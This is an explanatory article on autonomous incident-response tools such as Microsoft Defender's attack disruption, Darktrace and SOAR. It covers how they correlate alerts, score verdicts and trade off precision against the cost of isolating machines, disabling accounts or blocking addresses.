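# Autonomous incident response systems as high-risk defensive AI

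## What autonomous incident response is

Autonomous incident response is the use of software that detects an intrusion into an organisation's computers and acts to contain it without waiting for a person to approve. In a case Microsoft published in 2026, malicious code began running on a workstation at QNET, a direct-selling company. Microsoft's Defender software cut the machine off the network within 128 seconds of the first alert. No analyst had acted by then, and the one who picked up the incident "inherited an already-contained host".

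This account comes from Microsoft, the vendor, and the 128 seconds are counted from the first alert. By Microsoft's timeline, the user had opened the malicious file some time earlier. The system took 102 seconds to connect the alerts and choose an action, and 26 seconds to carry it out. Microsoft argues that waiting for a human decision could have let the attacker steal credentials and gain lasting access, which is plausible but can't be verified.

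### The team and its tools

The people who would otherwise have made that decision work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes SOCs as usually having four tiers. Junior analysts in Tier 1 sort incoming alerts and pass the serious ones to Tier 2 for investigation. Tier 3 handles major incidents and searches for intruders that no alert has revealed, while Tier 4 manages the whole operation. QNET has a small SOC, which, according to Microsoft, relies on Defender for the first five minutes of any severe incident.

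Analysts work from telemetry, the logs and signals that machines, accounts and networks produce when, for example, someone logs in, a program starts or a machine connects to an outside address. Many organisations gather it in a SIEM (security information and event management) platform, which raises an alert when activity matches a rule or departs from a baseline of normal activity. An alert triggered by harmless activity is a false positive, and a SOC can receive a great many of these. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), a guide from the country's cyber security agency, warns of "alert fatigue", in which analysts facing a flood of false positives miss real incidents or reach them late. More analysts would help, but they are expensive and scarce. Habibzadeh and colleagues cite figures that put labour at 80% of SOC budgets and the worldwide shortage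 of security staff at between 1.8 and 4 million people. Much of the demand for automation comes from the cost and shortage of staff, and not only from the speed of attackers.

Incident response is the work of confirming, containing, removing and recovering from an intrusion. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an "event" as any observable occurrence involving computing assets, such as a login attempt. An event with harmful consequences is an incident if analysis shows that it jeopardises, "without lawful authority", the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or of a system, or that it breaches the law or security policy. Availability means that the people entitled to use a system can use it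 when they need to.

Once a SOC has detected an incident, the first step is containment, which keeps it from spreading. Eradication then removes the malware and closes the ways back in, and recovery restores the affected systems, often from clean backups. Nelson and colleagues observe that organisations once finished all this within a day or two and now often need weeks or months. Containment takes very little of that time, but a delay in it can determine how much has to be cleaned up afterwards. Autonomous systems work mostly at this stage. They contain incidents mainly by disabling accounts, blocking traffic, and isolating hosts, which means cutting a machine off the network while usually leaving a channel open to the security software.

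Three families of product carry out these actions. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) runs on individual machines, or endpoints, such as workstations, phones and servers. *Improving Detection of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities and Incidents on Federal Government Systems* (Young, 2021), a memorandum from the White House budget office, described EDR as continuous monitoring of endpoints combined with "rules-based automated response and analysis capabilities", so the official US description of EDR included automated action by then. Extended detection and response (XDR) adds telemetry from accounts, email and cloud services. It can then combine an odd login and an odd program on the same employee's laptop into one incident, when each alone might be too weak to act on.

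The third family, security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR), connects an organisation's existing security tools and runs playbooks across them. A playbook is a written sequence of response steps. Nelson and colleagues use the word for instructions that people follow, while the Australian Signals Directorate uses it for the predefined steps that a SOAR platform executes. If an automated playbook isolates a machine without anyone approving that particular isolation, that is also autonomous response.

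The two designs differ in who chooses the action. With SOAR, someone in the organisation writes a rule in advance that sets which step follows a given alert. Microsoft contrasts this with its own "attack disruption", the feature used at QNET, which is built into its XDR product and relies on Microsoft's researchers and models to identify compromised assets. The customer's staff do not write the rule, though they may know their own network far better than the vendor does.

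### How much a person still does

Vendors use "automation" to describe quite different arrangements. In the more cautious ones, the software only identifies a suspicious machine and recommends isolating it, and an analyst does the isolating.

Other systems prepare an action but wait for a person to approve it before carrying it out. Darktrace, a British security company, offered a "Human Confirmation Mode" for new customers of its product Antigena that worked this way. Darktrace's *Stop the clock* describes an attack with ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. Antigena prepared a response to each stage of the attack, but no one approved the responses, so they had no effect and the attack continued. Darktrace uses the case to advertise removing the approval step, but the case does show the step's weakness, since containment can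 go no faster than the person who has to approve it.

A system can also act at once and leave a person to reverse the action, as Defender does. Defender's device isolation expires after a set time, and Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains how security staff can release a machine or re-enable an account after investigating.

Finally, a system can act within set bounds while nobody is watching. Darktrace's *The age of algorithms* describes an employee of a telecommunications firm who opened a malicious file at 7:05 on a Friday evening, just after the security team had left for the weekend. Darktrace's software raised an urgent alert nine seconds after encryption began. When the activity continued, the software stopped the ransomware from writing more encrypted files.

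Whether an automated action is reversible in practice or simply unwatched depends on the staff as much as on the software. Suppose a system wrongly isolates a machine that a business needs. On a Tuesday morning, somebody calls the SOC and the machine is back within minutes. Even with the same product and settings, the same mistake on a Friday night lasts until a timer runs out or somebody notices.

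The names of settings also don't always show which arrangement a customer has. Microsoft lets administrators set a level of automation for each group of devices, and the "semi" level ordinarily requires a person to approve the clean-up of at least some threats. But according to Microsoft's configuration instructions, attack disruption still runs on these devices without manual approval, so "semi" does not give administrators a say over every containment. To exempt a group, an administrator has to choose "no automated response", which Microsoft advises against for all but a few devices.

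Nelson and colleagues lean slightly towards human control. They recommend that incident handlers be able to choose and perform containment manually, instead of or alongside automatic containment, but list automatic containment only as something for organisations to consider.

### From intrusion prevention to SOC agents

Software that acts on its own detections was already familiar in 2007, when NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* replaced a 2001 publication. An intrusion prevention system does everything an intrusion detection system does and "can also attempt to stop possible incidents", according to a summary circulated on the Information Security News mailing list. In a bulletin on the guide, NIST (2007) called such systems essential to the security of nearly every organisation. They typically took narrow actions, such as dropping a suspect connection.

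In 2011 the US Department of Defense adopted the broader idea of "active cyber defense", a coordinated capability to find and counter threats in real time. A few years later Herring and Willett, working at the National Security Agency, set out a design for it in *Active Cyber Defense*. They started from a 2013 industry report, which found that most intruders needed hours to break in while network owners needed months to notice. In their design, sensors observe the network, analytics interpret the observations, a decision step selects a response and an action step carries it out. A common messaging layer coordinates the tools. All of this has to happen in "cyber-relevant time", which they deliberately define loosely. It can mean nanoseconds when programs compete inside one computer, or minutes when people are at the keyboard.

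Herring and Willett wanted actions to be "automatable and not inherently automatic", and compared the arrangement to an aircraft's autopilot, which the pilot switches on or off as conditions require. With automation off, recommended actions would queue for a human operator. The owner of each network had the final say. SHARKSEER, an early working example, combined commercial products at the edge of military networks to analyse incoming traffic and block or pass it. Herring and Willett also warned that a clever adversary might use badly designed security automation to attack its owner.

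Commercial products developed in the same direction under a series of new names. Chuvakin (2013), then an analyst at the research firm Gartner, chose "endpoint threat detection and response" for a new class of tools, and by 2015 the industry had shortened it to EDR. According to SecurityWeek's *Automation and Orchestration Have Evolved to Become Indispensable Security Tools*, Gartner coined "SOAR" in 2017 for platforms that had grown out of incident response and case management software. TechTarget's *Is SOAR dead or alive?* describes SOAR as deterministic, meaning the same input leads to the same steps.

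Microsoft made full automation the default for organisations that began using Defender for Endpoint, its EDR product, on or after 16 August 2020 and had not yet set up device groups, according to its *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*. In January 2021 it also moved existing customers who had opted into previews from approval to full automation, as israelcohen (2021) announced on the company's blog in *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*. These defaults covered the clean-up of malicious items. Packt's *Microsoft Defender XDR's automatic attack disruption* dates attack disruption, which contains whole machines and accounts, to 2022. Microsoft later extended it to customers who had deployed only Defender for Endpoint. Under the autopilot principle an operator decides to turn automation on, but with defaults like these an organisation may have autonomous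 response without anyone there having decided to adopt it.

The newest products are SOC agents, software generally built on large language models that takes over parts of an analyst's work. Some support a human team, as in the attack on a customer of the security firm Ontinue that Patel describes in *The Seven-Minute Ransomware Containment*. His title credits "agentic AI" with stopping the attack, though according to his text, Ontinue's human defenders stopped it using the AI. Others act alone, such as the agent that Blackpoint Cyber (2026) released in July 2026. It contains attacks on Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts in under two minutes on average, and in 21 seconds at best, while human analysts oversee it. The company trained it on years of its own analysts' decisions and ran it alongside them before letting it act. The announcement mentions large language models in general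 but does not state that the agent is one.

That announcement presents the agent as "the first generally available autonomous response capability", which cannot be true of the market as a whole, given what Microsoft and Darktrace were already selling. Blackpoint Cyber's *The Clock Is Ticking*, published the same day, describes it only as the company's own first. The two texts also describe the training data differently, one as evidence from hundreds of breaches and nearly a million accounts, and the other as evidence from thousands of breaches and millions of accounts.

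According to their makers, Microsoft Defender, Darktrace's autonomous response and Blackpoint's agent all contain threats without waiting for human approval, and Microsoft is testing an extension of account containment to the identity services of Okta and Amazon Web Services. This list is surely incomplete. Vendors also choose which cases to publish, and those of QNET, the telecommunications firm and Ontinue's customer all involve real attacks that were successfully contained.

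### Protecting availability by removing it

Nelson and colleagues' first example of an incident is a flood of connection requests that makes a service unavailable to its legitimate users. Isolating a workstation also makes it unavailable to its legitimate user, and disabling an account shuts out its owner whether or not an intruder was using it. This is worthwhile when the system has judged correctly. QNET lost the use of one workstation for a while, but the attack went no further. However, the Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly configured SOAR platform may mistake ordinary behaviour for an incident, isolate the source and disrupt the services that depend on it. The result for users of those services is much the same as if an attacker had caused the disruption. It may not count as an incident under the main part of NIST's definition, which covers harm done "without lawful authority",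 because the organisation authorised the tool.

Autonomous incident response tools are built to protect availability, but they work by taking it away, and they do so before anyone has looked at the incident. The question is what this means for the organisations that switch them on and for the people who depend on those organisations' services.

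## How a system decides to act on an alert

An autonomous system first joins related alerts into one incident. It then scores how likely it is that an attacker controls a particular machine or account, chooses an action and carries it out. Microsoft, which is still the only source on the QNET case, published a time for each step.

### The QNET timeline

At 09:23:20 UTC, two of Defender's detection engines raised alerts about the same workstation. One flagged suspicious commands, and the other matched the activity to a pattern that Microsoft associates with real attacks rather than legitimate use of the same tools. At 09:25:02, Defender decided to isolate the workstation because the evidence pointed to malicious code already running under the user's account on that machine alone, with no sign of the attacker moving elsewhere. It started the isolation playbook at 09:25:16 and finished at 09:25:28.

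Microsoft's post is inconsistent about how much of the attack came before the first alert. In its timeline, the user opened the malicious file between 08:30 and 09:22, but a table further down puts this at about 09:23:20. If the timeline is right, the attacker's code had been on the machine for between three and a half and 55 minutes before Defender isolated it. CyberExperts (2026), summarising the case that August, reported that the second stage of the attack never arrived, but Microsoft's timeline has that stage running at 09:23:20. Microsoft consistently reports that it saw no further downloads and no spread to other machines after the isolation.

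### Joining alerts into an incident

*GraphWeaver* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes how Microsoft joins alerts for Defender. Two alerts from the same organisation are linked if they share an "entity", such as a file, a user account or an internet address, and occur close enough together in time. For weaker evidence, such as a shared file name, GraphWeaver keeps the link only if Microsoft's threat intelligence already connects the item with malicious activity. Alerts that are linked, directly or through other alerts, form an incident. GraphWeaver runs every few minutes, so Defender may have joined QNET's alerts by a quicker route.

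Freitas and Gharib warn that false links between alerts can lead to unwarranted action against harmless devices or users, disrupting a company's vital operations. They also describe "black hole" incidents, in which an organisation's alerts all start to link up indiscriminately. Much of this risk comes from detection rules that customers write themselves. These rules produce nearly half of all alerts, and some produce thousands a day that are of little use. GraphWeaver checks how noisy a rule has been before linking its alerts with those from Microsoft's own detectors.

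Freitas and Gharib estimate that 99% of links are correct, based on customer feedback and a manual review of thousands of links. They acknowledge that people can check only a tiny fraction of the billions of links Defender handles each month. Small error rates also add up across the links in an incident. If errors were independent, an incident with ten links would have a 90% chance of having no false links, and an incident with 50 links would have about a 60% chance. Most false links probably just add an irrelevant alert for an analyst to discard, but an autonomous system might contain a machine because of one.

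The evidence also depends on what the customer has installed. According to Microsoft's configuration instructions, a detection that relies on signals from cloud applications works only for customers who have deployed the product that collects them. The actions a system can take also depend on which products are installed. Two organisations could therefore suffer the same attack and get different verdicts, or the same verdict but different containment.

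### Scoring the verdict

Once the alerts form an incident, the software must work out which files, addresses, accounts and machines in it belong to the attack. *Web Scale Graph Mining for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes TITAN, a Microsoft system that helps with this by giving each item a reputation score from 0 (harmless) to 1 (malicious), with 0.5 for unknown. Starting scores come from expert review, detection rules and the experience of other customers. On average, these mark 58% of items as harmless and 3% as malicious, leaving 39% unknown.

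TITAN scores the unknown items through what Freitas and Gharib call "guilt by association". It builds a network of organisations, incidents, alerts and items, and repeatedly replaces each unknown score with a weighted average of its neighbours' scores until the scores stabilise. An unknown address with two equally strong links, to items scored 1 and 0.5, would move to 0.75 in the first round. Items with confident starting scores keep them throughout, so they influence their neighbours' scores even if their own are wrong.

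The last step is calibration. A score of 0.8 is well calibrated if about 80% of the items with that score are malicious. Raw scores from a network like this are often poorly calibrated, so TITAN rescales them against a sample of items whose status Microsoft believes it knows. Without calibration, people can use the scores to rank items by how suspicious they are, but can't treat a score as a probability and weigh it against the harm a mistake would do.

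TITAN is only one input to attack disruption. Microsoft's documentation lists graph models, decision trees, neural networks and small language models among the system's components. Freitas and Gharib withhold the weights behind TITAN's starting scores, so an outsider can follow the method but not reproduce a verdict.

### Choosing what to contain

After a system detects an attack, it still has to choose a response. When Microsoft first extended attack disruption to email fraud, it described a stage between detection and response in which the software classifies the type of attack and identifies the assets under the attacker's control. If an attacker is using a stolen account, containing the account may be enough. But at QNET the malicious code was running on the workstation and could have continued without the account.

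The available actions also limit what a system can decide to do. Microsoft's automatic device isolation entered preview only in May 2026 and is aimed at end-user workstations, according to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*. Until then, attack disruption had worked mainly by containing accounts, and Microsoft acknowledges that stopping an attack like the one at QNET took manual work.

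### Rare attacks and false alarms

The system has to turn a score into a yes or a no. Compromised machines are rare, so even a tiny error rate among the harmless ones can produce more false alarms than real detections. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) explains this with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. The disease affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 are ill and 99 of them test positive, but so do 9,999 of the healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. The base-rate fallacy is judging the result by the test's accuracy while ignoring how rare the disease is.

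When attacks are rare, even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector watches 1,000 machines for 100 days, or 100,000 device-days. An attacker controls the machine on 10 of those device-days, and the detector catches 99% of these, or 9.9 on average. If it also flags 0.1% of the harmless device-days, it raises about 100 false alarms. Its precision, the share of positive verdicts that are correct, is then 9.9 divided by 109.9, or 9%. A system that isolated a machine on every alarm would be wrong about ten times out of eleven.

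| False-positive rate per device-day | False alarms in 100,000 device-days | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 99% |

A precision of 99% therefore requires a false-positive rate of about one in a million. Catching more attacks barely helps, because with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, even a detector that caught every attack would have a precision of only 9%.

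Axelsson's own example was a small network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even a detector that caught both would have to flag no more than about one in 100,000 harmless events for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. He compared this requirement with published tests, in which several detectors had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high, though the best came close. Those results are too old to be strong evidence about current products, and Axelsson acknowledged that his rates were assumptions. He also pointed out that the required false-alarm rate depends on the unit of analysis. If a detector makes 1,000 judgements about each machine every day, one false alarm per million device-days means one per billion judgements.

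Axelsson worried about alert fatigue in a human security officer. An officer who starts ignoring alerts weakens security, but also protects harmless machines from the detector's mistakes. An autonomous system has no such officer, so each false alarm that passes its threshold cuts somebody off. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every signal is expensive because so many are false, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise. Waiting can bring in more evidence, but it also gives a real attacker more time.

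Requiring two detectors to agree is another way to get more evidence, and it can be much faster. If each has a false-positive rate of one in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will flag only one in a million harmless device-days, the rate that 99% precision requires. They will still agree on 98% of the compromised ones.

However, real detectors may not be independent. For example, both may flag an unusual but legitimate tool run by an administrator. If the second detector also fires on one in ten of the first one's false alarms, the combined false-positive rate is one in 10,000, and precision falls to about 50%. Microsoft describes the two engines at QNET as independent, but they were monitoring the same activity on the same machine, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate observations would be. Microsoft does not report how often both engines are wrong together.

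### What "99% precision" tells a customer

Microsoft says it keeps the threshold for device isolation at 99% precision. In its documentation, it reports precision of "99% or higher based on real production data" for containment generally. In an older version of the documentation, it claimed only a high signal-to-noise ratio and gave no number.

Precision is the right kind of figure to publish because it already takes the rarity of attacks into account, whereas a claim of 99% accuracy could hide the base-rate problem, as it does with the medical test. If the published figure is correct, about one containment in a hundred affects something harmless. In the example above, that would be one wrong isolation in about a million device-days. This would be impressive, and there is some evidence for it. Freitas and Gharib report 99% precision for disruptions after TITAN's introduction and cite customer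 feedback and expert review of thousands of incidents. Microsoft also tests new detectors in an audit mode and releases them in stages.

The figure depends partly on how Microsoft decides that a containment was correct. Microsoft says it classifies true and false positives using machine-learning outputs, correlation across products and expert judgement, so some of the evidence comes from the same family of systems that made the decision. TITAN's evaluation has a similar weakness because its "ground truth" includes the output of Microsoft's other highly rated detectors. If TITAN and those detectors make the same mistake, the test may count it as a success. Customer feedback can correct some of these errors if customers notice and report them.

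The 99% figure is also an average over a very large number of organisations, and performance can vary among them. The precision of TITAN's reputation scores, for example, ranged from 82% to 99% across 12 regions, and Freitas and Gharib found that performance tended to drop in smaller regions and in those with few malicious items. Each of these numbers is the mean of two precisions, one for malicious items and one for harmless ones, so where the mean was 82%, the precision for malicious items could have been as low as 64%. These are scores for individual items, not final decisions to contain, so they don't contradict the 99%. But the average may not apply to a company with unusual software and few attacks.

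A company would find it hard to check a system's precision from its own experience. Suppose it sees five containments in a year, all of them correct. A system with 99% precision would produce that result 95% of the time, but one with 90% precision would still produce it 59% of the time. The company would need about 300 correct containments in a row to be 95% confident that the system's precision was at least 99%.

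Precision also does not measure how many attacks the system misses, and a vendor can raise it by having the system act only in the most obvious cases. It does not show the total number of containments, how long the mistaken ones last or which machines they affect. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers should analyse false positives as deeply as true ones. For someone deciding whether to switch on autonomous response, a description of the 1% of containments that were mistaken would be more useful than a more exact precision figure.

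### When containment is worth its cost

No single level of precision is right for every machine, because the costs of missing an attack and of acting on a false alarm vary from machine to machine. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general principle of choosing the option with the lowest expected cost, given the probability of each outcome. *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003) uses expected cost to find an intrusion detector's best trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. *A Decision Analysis Method for Evaluating Computer Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2004) adds that a detector's value depends on how hostile its environment is as well as on its accuracy.

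Lee, Fan and colleagues (2002) model the costs of missed attacks, correct responses and false alarms in *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*. The cost of a missed attack is the damage it does. The cost of a correct response is the effort of responding, plus any damage the attack did beforehand. If a false alarm triggers a response, the cost is the effort of responding plus a penalty for disrupting legitimate activity. They suggest setting this penalty equal to the damage from a denial-of-service attack on the same resource, because legitimate users lose access in both cases.

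These costs imply a simple rule for containment. Let p be the probability that the machine is compromised, L the loss that containment would avoid if it is, and C the cost of containing it needlessly. Leaving the machine alone has an expected cost of p·L, and containing it has an expected cost of (1−p)·C. Containment is therefore worthwhile when p·L > (1−p)·C, or equivalently, when p > C/(C+L).

In an example with invented but plausible figures, isolating a laptop needlessly costs $500 in lost work, while isolating it during a real attack avoids a loss of $50,000. Isolation is then worthwhile if the probability of a real attack is above 500/50,500, or about 1%. Even the alerts from the detector with 9% precision are worth acting on, since its 100 false alarms would cost $50,000 and its 9.9 correct isolations would save $495,000.

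A directory server holds an organisation's accounts and controls who can log in. Suppose that isolating it needlessly stops most of the staff from working and costs $2 million. An intruder who controls it could take over every account, so suppose that isolating it during a real attack avoids a $5 million loss. The threshold is then 2/7, or about 29%. This is far higher than the laptop's threshold but still far below 99%, so the rule seems to permit automatic isolation of the directory server as well.

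That conclusion assumes that the only alternative is to do nothing. Suppose that disabling the one account the intruder is using would avoid $4.8 million of the $5 million loss at almost no cost. Isolating the server as well then avoids only another $200,000 and still risks $2 million, so the threshold rises to 91%. For a critical machine, having a narrower action available can matter more than the accuracy of the verdict. Microsoft's practice is consistent with this. According to its early announcement, the software identifies "network-critical assets" and avoids containing them. The current documentation describes specific blocking mechanisms for critical assets that are meant to avoid lost productivity.

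The cost rule needs p for the case at hand, but a precision of 99% is an average over all the cases in which the system acts. If nine containments in ten had a 99.9% chance of being right and the tenth had a 91% chance, the overall precision would still be 99%. The average may also come mostly from workstations, in which case it may not hold for a directory server, which handles logins from the whole organisation and ordinarily behaves very differently from a laptop.

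Lee and colleagues tested a simpler version of cost-sensitive response on a public dataset from a simulated military network. Their system responded to an attack only when the expected damage was at least as great as the cost of responding, and otherwise logged it. They measured savings on a scale from 0%, for never responding, to 100%, for detecting every attack and applying this rule to each one. The cost-sensitive models scored between 88% and 96%, compared with 71% to 79% when the same models responded to every attack they detected. All the models had error rates below 0.2%, and the more accurate models did not reliably have lower total costs.

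The cost figures in that test were the researchers' own relative scores, and they show how hard such figures are to get right. Lee and colleagues gave a Windows workstation an importance of 1 and a firewall an importance of 5, then multiplied both the damage from an attack and the cost of responding by that score. The multiplier cancels out, so any response that is worthwhile on the workstation is also worthwhile on the firewall, even though a mistake on the firewall could cut off the whole office. Lee and colleagues caution that such costs vary from site to site and that attempts to quantify everything usually mislead. A vendor with hundreds of thousands of customers is unlikely to know C for each of their machines.

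### When the errors come together

The rule can fail even with the right p, L and C for every machine, because it is applied to each machine separately. Lee and colleagues likewise calculate a system's total cost by adding up the costs of individual events, which works if one mistake doesn't affect the cost of the next.

Wrong containments can do much more harm when they happen together than when they are spread out, even if the system's precision is the same. Suppose a company's system makes 1,000 containments in a year and ten are wrong, which is a precision of 99%. Each mistake isolates one of ten servers that share the work of processing orders. If the mistakes fall in different months, the other nine servers cover for the missing one each time at a cost of $1,000, for a total of $10,000. If the system isolates all ten servers in the same minute, the company cannot take orders until somebody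 restores them, and the outage might cost $1 million, a hundred times as much.

The average number of wrong isolations doesn't show how likely they are to affect many servers together. If each of ten servers has a 1% chance of being wrongly isolated during a year, the expected number of wrong isolations is 0.1, whether or not the errors are related. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten servers are wrongly isolated that year is 1 in 10^20, which is too small to plan for. If a single cause always affects all ten together, the chance is 1 in 100.

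Alerts in these systems can easily share a cause. The servers probably run the same software, so an update that makes one of them behave oddly will do the same to the rest. The same detectors also monitor them, so a faulty detector can be wrong about all of them at once. In TITAN, an alert that has already led to automatic disruption starts with a score of 1, so if that disruption was a mistake, the alert could raise the scores of the items linked to it. Freitas and Gharib don't report that this has happened, and the links in TITAN's network weaken and expire with time, which should limit the effect. Attackers could also cause errors deliberately. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) cites a SANS Institute paper warning that an attacker could, under certain conditions, use the new isolation function to disable all user accounts.

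The cost rule can account for some of this if C stands for the extra harm of one more containment, given everything already cut off. With $50,000 at stake on each server, the threshold for isolating the first of the ten is about 2%. If isolating the tenth would turn a slow service into a $1 million outage, its threshold is about 95%. The probability also needs adjusting, because ten alerts from the same detector about ten identical servers may all result from one mistake. They should raise confidence less than ten unrelated pieces of evidence would.

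But a real ransomware attack also produces many alerts in a short time. Microsoft's early announcement describes an attacker encrypting hundreds of devices within minutes, and estimates that an analyst has less than 20 minutes to respond effectively once the attacker starts deploying the ransomware. A system that becomes more cautious with each machine it contains will avoid the worst self-inflicted outages, but it will also be slowest to respond to fast-spreading attacks.

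## What isolation, account disabling and blocking stop, and what they break

The harm from a wrong verdict and the benefit of a right one both depend on which action the system takes. Isolating a host limits what one machine can reach. Disabling an account limits where one person or program can log in, and blocking an address stops other machines from exchanging traffic with whatever is using it. Microsoft's attack disruption can do all three without approval.

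### Isolating a machine

After Defender isolates a workstation, the machine stays connected to Microsoft's security service, so analysts can keep examining it remotely. *Isolate Endpoints from Network* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), explains that isolation stops an intruder from getting into the host, moving from it to other machines or controlling it. The intruder also can't copy any more data out.

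Malicious code stays on an isolated machine, and code that needs no further instructions could keep damaging files stored there. The user loses email, shared files and every application that runs over the network. According to Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device*, a Windows user sees a message about the isolation. Users of other systems get no such notice and may mistake the isolation for an ordinary network fault.

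Selective isolation leaves chosen programs or destinations connected. An organisation might keep Outlook and Teams working so that security staff can reach the user, although this works only with the "classic" versions of both. Each exception makes isolation less disruptive but leaves a connection that an intruder might use.

Isolating a machine usually affects only that machine. The main exception is a server that hosts virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share the server's hardware. If Defender isolates a server running Microsoft's Hyper-V, it cuts off every virtual machine on it, so an analyst could see one isolated host in the console when 20 services have been lost.

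An administrator normally undoes an isolation by clicking a button, but the isolated machine has to receive the instruction, and Microsoft warns that this can fail. A machine that sends all its traffic through a virtual private network (VPN) can't reach the security service once isolated, and one that relies on a web proxy may not recover. Microsoft provides release scripts for unresponsive Windows machines, but each script works on only one machine and expires after three days. If a mistake cut off 500 such machines, staff might need 500 scripts, unless a timer released the machines first.

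Isolation can also take effect long after the alert. If a machine is off when the isolation command goes out, Defender keeps trying for up to three days, so a laptop closed on Friday evening may lose its connection on Monday morning.

### Disabling an account or containing it

Disabling an account changes its record in the directory. For an Active Directory account, Defender makes the change through the domain controllers, the servers that run the directory. If the organisation copies its accounts to Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud directory, Microsoft disables the account there too. The intruder can no longer use it to log in to anything that relies on either directory.

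Disabling an account locks out its owner as well as the attacker. The owner may lose email, the payroll system and the VPN at once, on every device. Disabling a "service account", which many applications and backup jobs use to log in, can affect even more people, because it can stop an application that thousands rely on. In its report on a 2025 attack on a public sector organisation, Microsoft acknowledges that responders can't simply turn off service accounts or domain controllers without risking business continuity.

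In 2023 Microsoft added a different action to attack disruption, "containing" a user, which leaves the directory record unchanged and has every machine running Defender restrict the account. Depending on the attack, the machines may reject its logins, block its remote access to files, filter some of its remote commands or end its open sessions. Microsoft argues for this design on the grounds that the directory is a single point of failure. An intruder who controls a domain controller can override a change made there, but would find it harder to override restrictions that each machine enforces separately.

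Containment protects only the machines that run Defender. The account remains active in the directory, so containment alone would not necessarily keep an intruder out of cloud email. The legitimate owner may be puzzled to find that email still works in a browser while the file server rejects the same account.

Containing an account and disabling it can complement each other. At about 4 a.m. on a Friday in August 2023, intruders took over an administrator's account at a medical research lab. Defender contained the account, which stopped the intruders from exploring the network further. The lab's security team then ended the intruders' sessions on two servers and disabled the account in the directory. The lab did not have the Microsoft product that would have disabled it automatically.

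User containment ends automatically within five days. According to Microsoft, only a Global Administrator can end it sooner, and the company advises customers to reserve that role for emergencies. Few people should hold the role, so a wrongly contained employee may have to wait for one of them. Containing a user on a domain controller also changes a policy that all the domain controllers share, and releasing the user changes it again. Microsoft describes this as expected behaviour, but an action against one account can therefore alter the configuration of the servers that handle everyone's logins.

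A disabled account can keep working for a while. When someone logs in, Entra ID issues an access token, which applications accept without checking the directory each time. According to Microsoft, it lasts an hour by default. A second token, the refresh token, lets the application obtain new access tokens without asking for the password again. Revoking the refresh token stops the renewals, but an access token already issued normally remains valid until it expires. Many web applications also issue their own session tokens, which Entra ID cannot directly revoke. Some applications support "continuous access evaluation", which can end access almost at once.

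A system that disables an account in seconds may still leave an intruder inside some applications for up to an hour, and inside others for longer. Vendors usually measure response time up to the moment the system finishes its action, but the intruder may lose access later.

CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025) warns that ending sessions by revoking tokens may also disrupt operations and makes users sign in again. The commands it lists apply to every account in the organisation. That is reasonable if an intruder may hold anybody's tokens, but it affects far more people than ending one person's sessions.

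### Blocking an address

A firewall can block an IP address for a whole network, or each machine can block it separately. Defender uses the second method against a suspicious device that does not run Defender itself. It identifies the device's IP address, and every machine running Defender then refuses traffic to and from that address. The intruder can no longer reach those machines from that address, but can still reach any machine without Defender.

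Everyone in an office may share one public IP address, and mobile operators commonly put many customers behind the same one, so an address often doesn't identify a single machine, let alone a person. Suppose an attacker tries stolen passwords on a bank's website over a mobile network. Blocking the address stops the attacker for as long as they keep it, but may also shut out hundreds of the bank's customers who use the same operator and see only a page that won't load. The block is easy to remove, but the bank's security team may not learn of the problem for hours because none of the people affected work there.

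IP addresses inside an organisation also move between machines. When a contained device gets a new address, Microsoft Defender blocks the new one and releases the old one, which can take up to five minutes. If a harmless machine receives the old address in the meantime, Defender may block that machine too.

When an analyst contains a device by hand, Defender warns them if another machine is using the same address or if the device is part of the network's own equipment, such as the router everyone else connects through. The analyst can then decide whether to go ahead, but in an autonomous response the software has to make that decision. Microsoft also recommends containing no more than 100 devices at a time, because larger numbers could slow down the machines that do the blocking.

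### From a laptop to an industrial controller

Mistakenly isolating a domain controller does far more harm than mistakenly isolating a laptop, but domain controllers are also where containment could do the most good. Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* reports that intruders breach a domain controller in more than 78% of human-operated attacks. In more than 35% of cases, they spread the ransomware mainly from a domain controller.

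Microsoft Defender contains such servers only partly. It identifies a machine's role and blocks particular ports and directions of traffic, so that the server can't spread an attack but can still handle logins. It does the same for servers that translate names into addresses or assign addresses to machines. In an attack on a manufacturer, an intruder who controlled a domain controller began encrypting other machines from it. Microsoft reports that Defender partly contained the server and blocked the encryption on the targeted machines it protected. Microsoft gives no figures on whether employees could log in normally while the server was contained.

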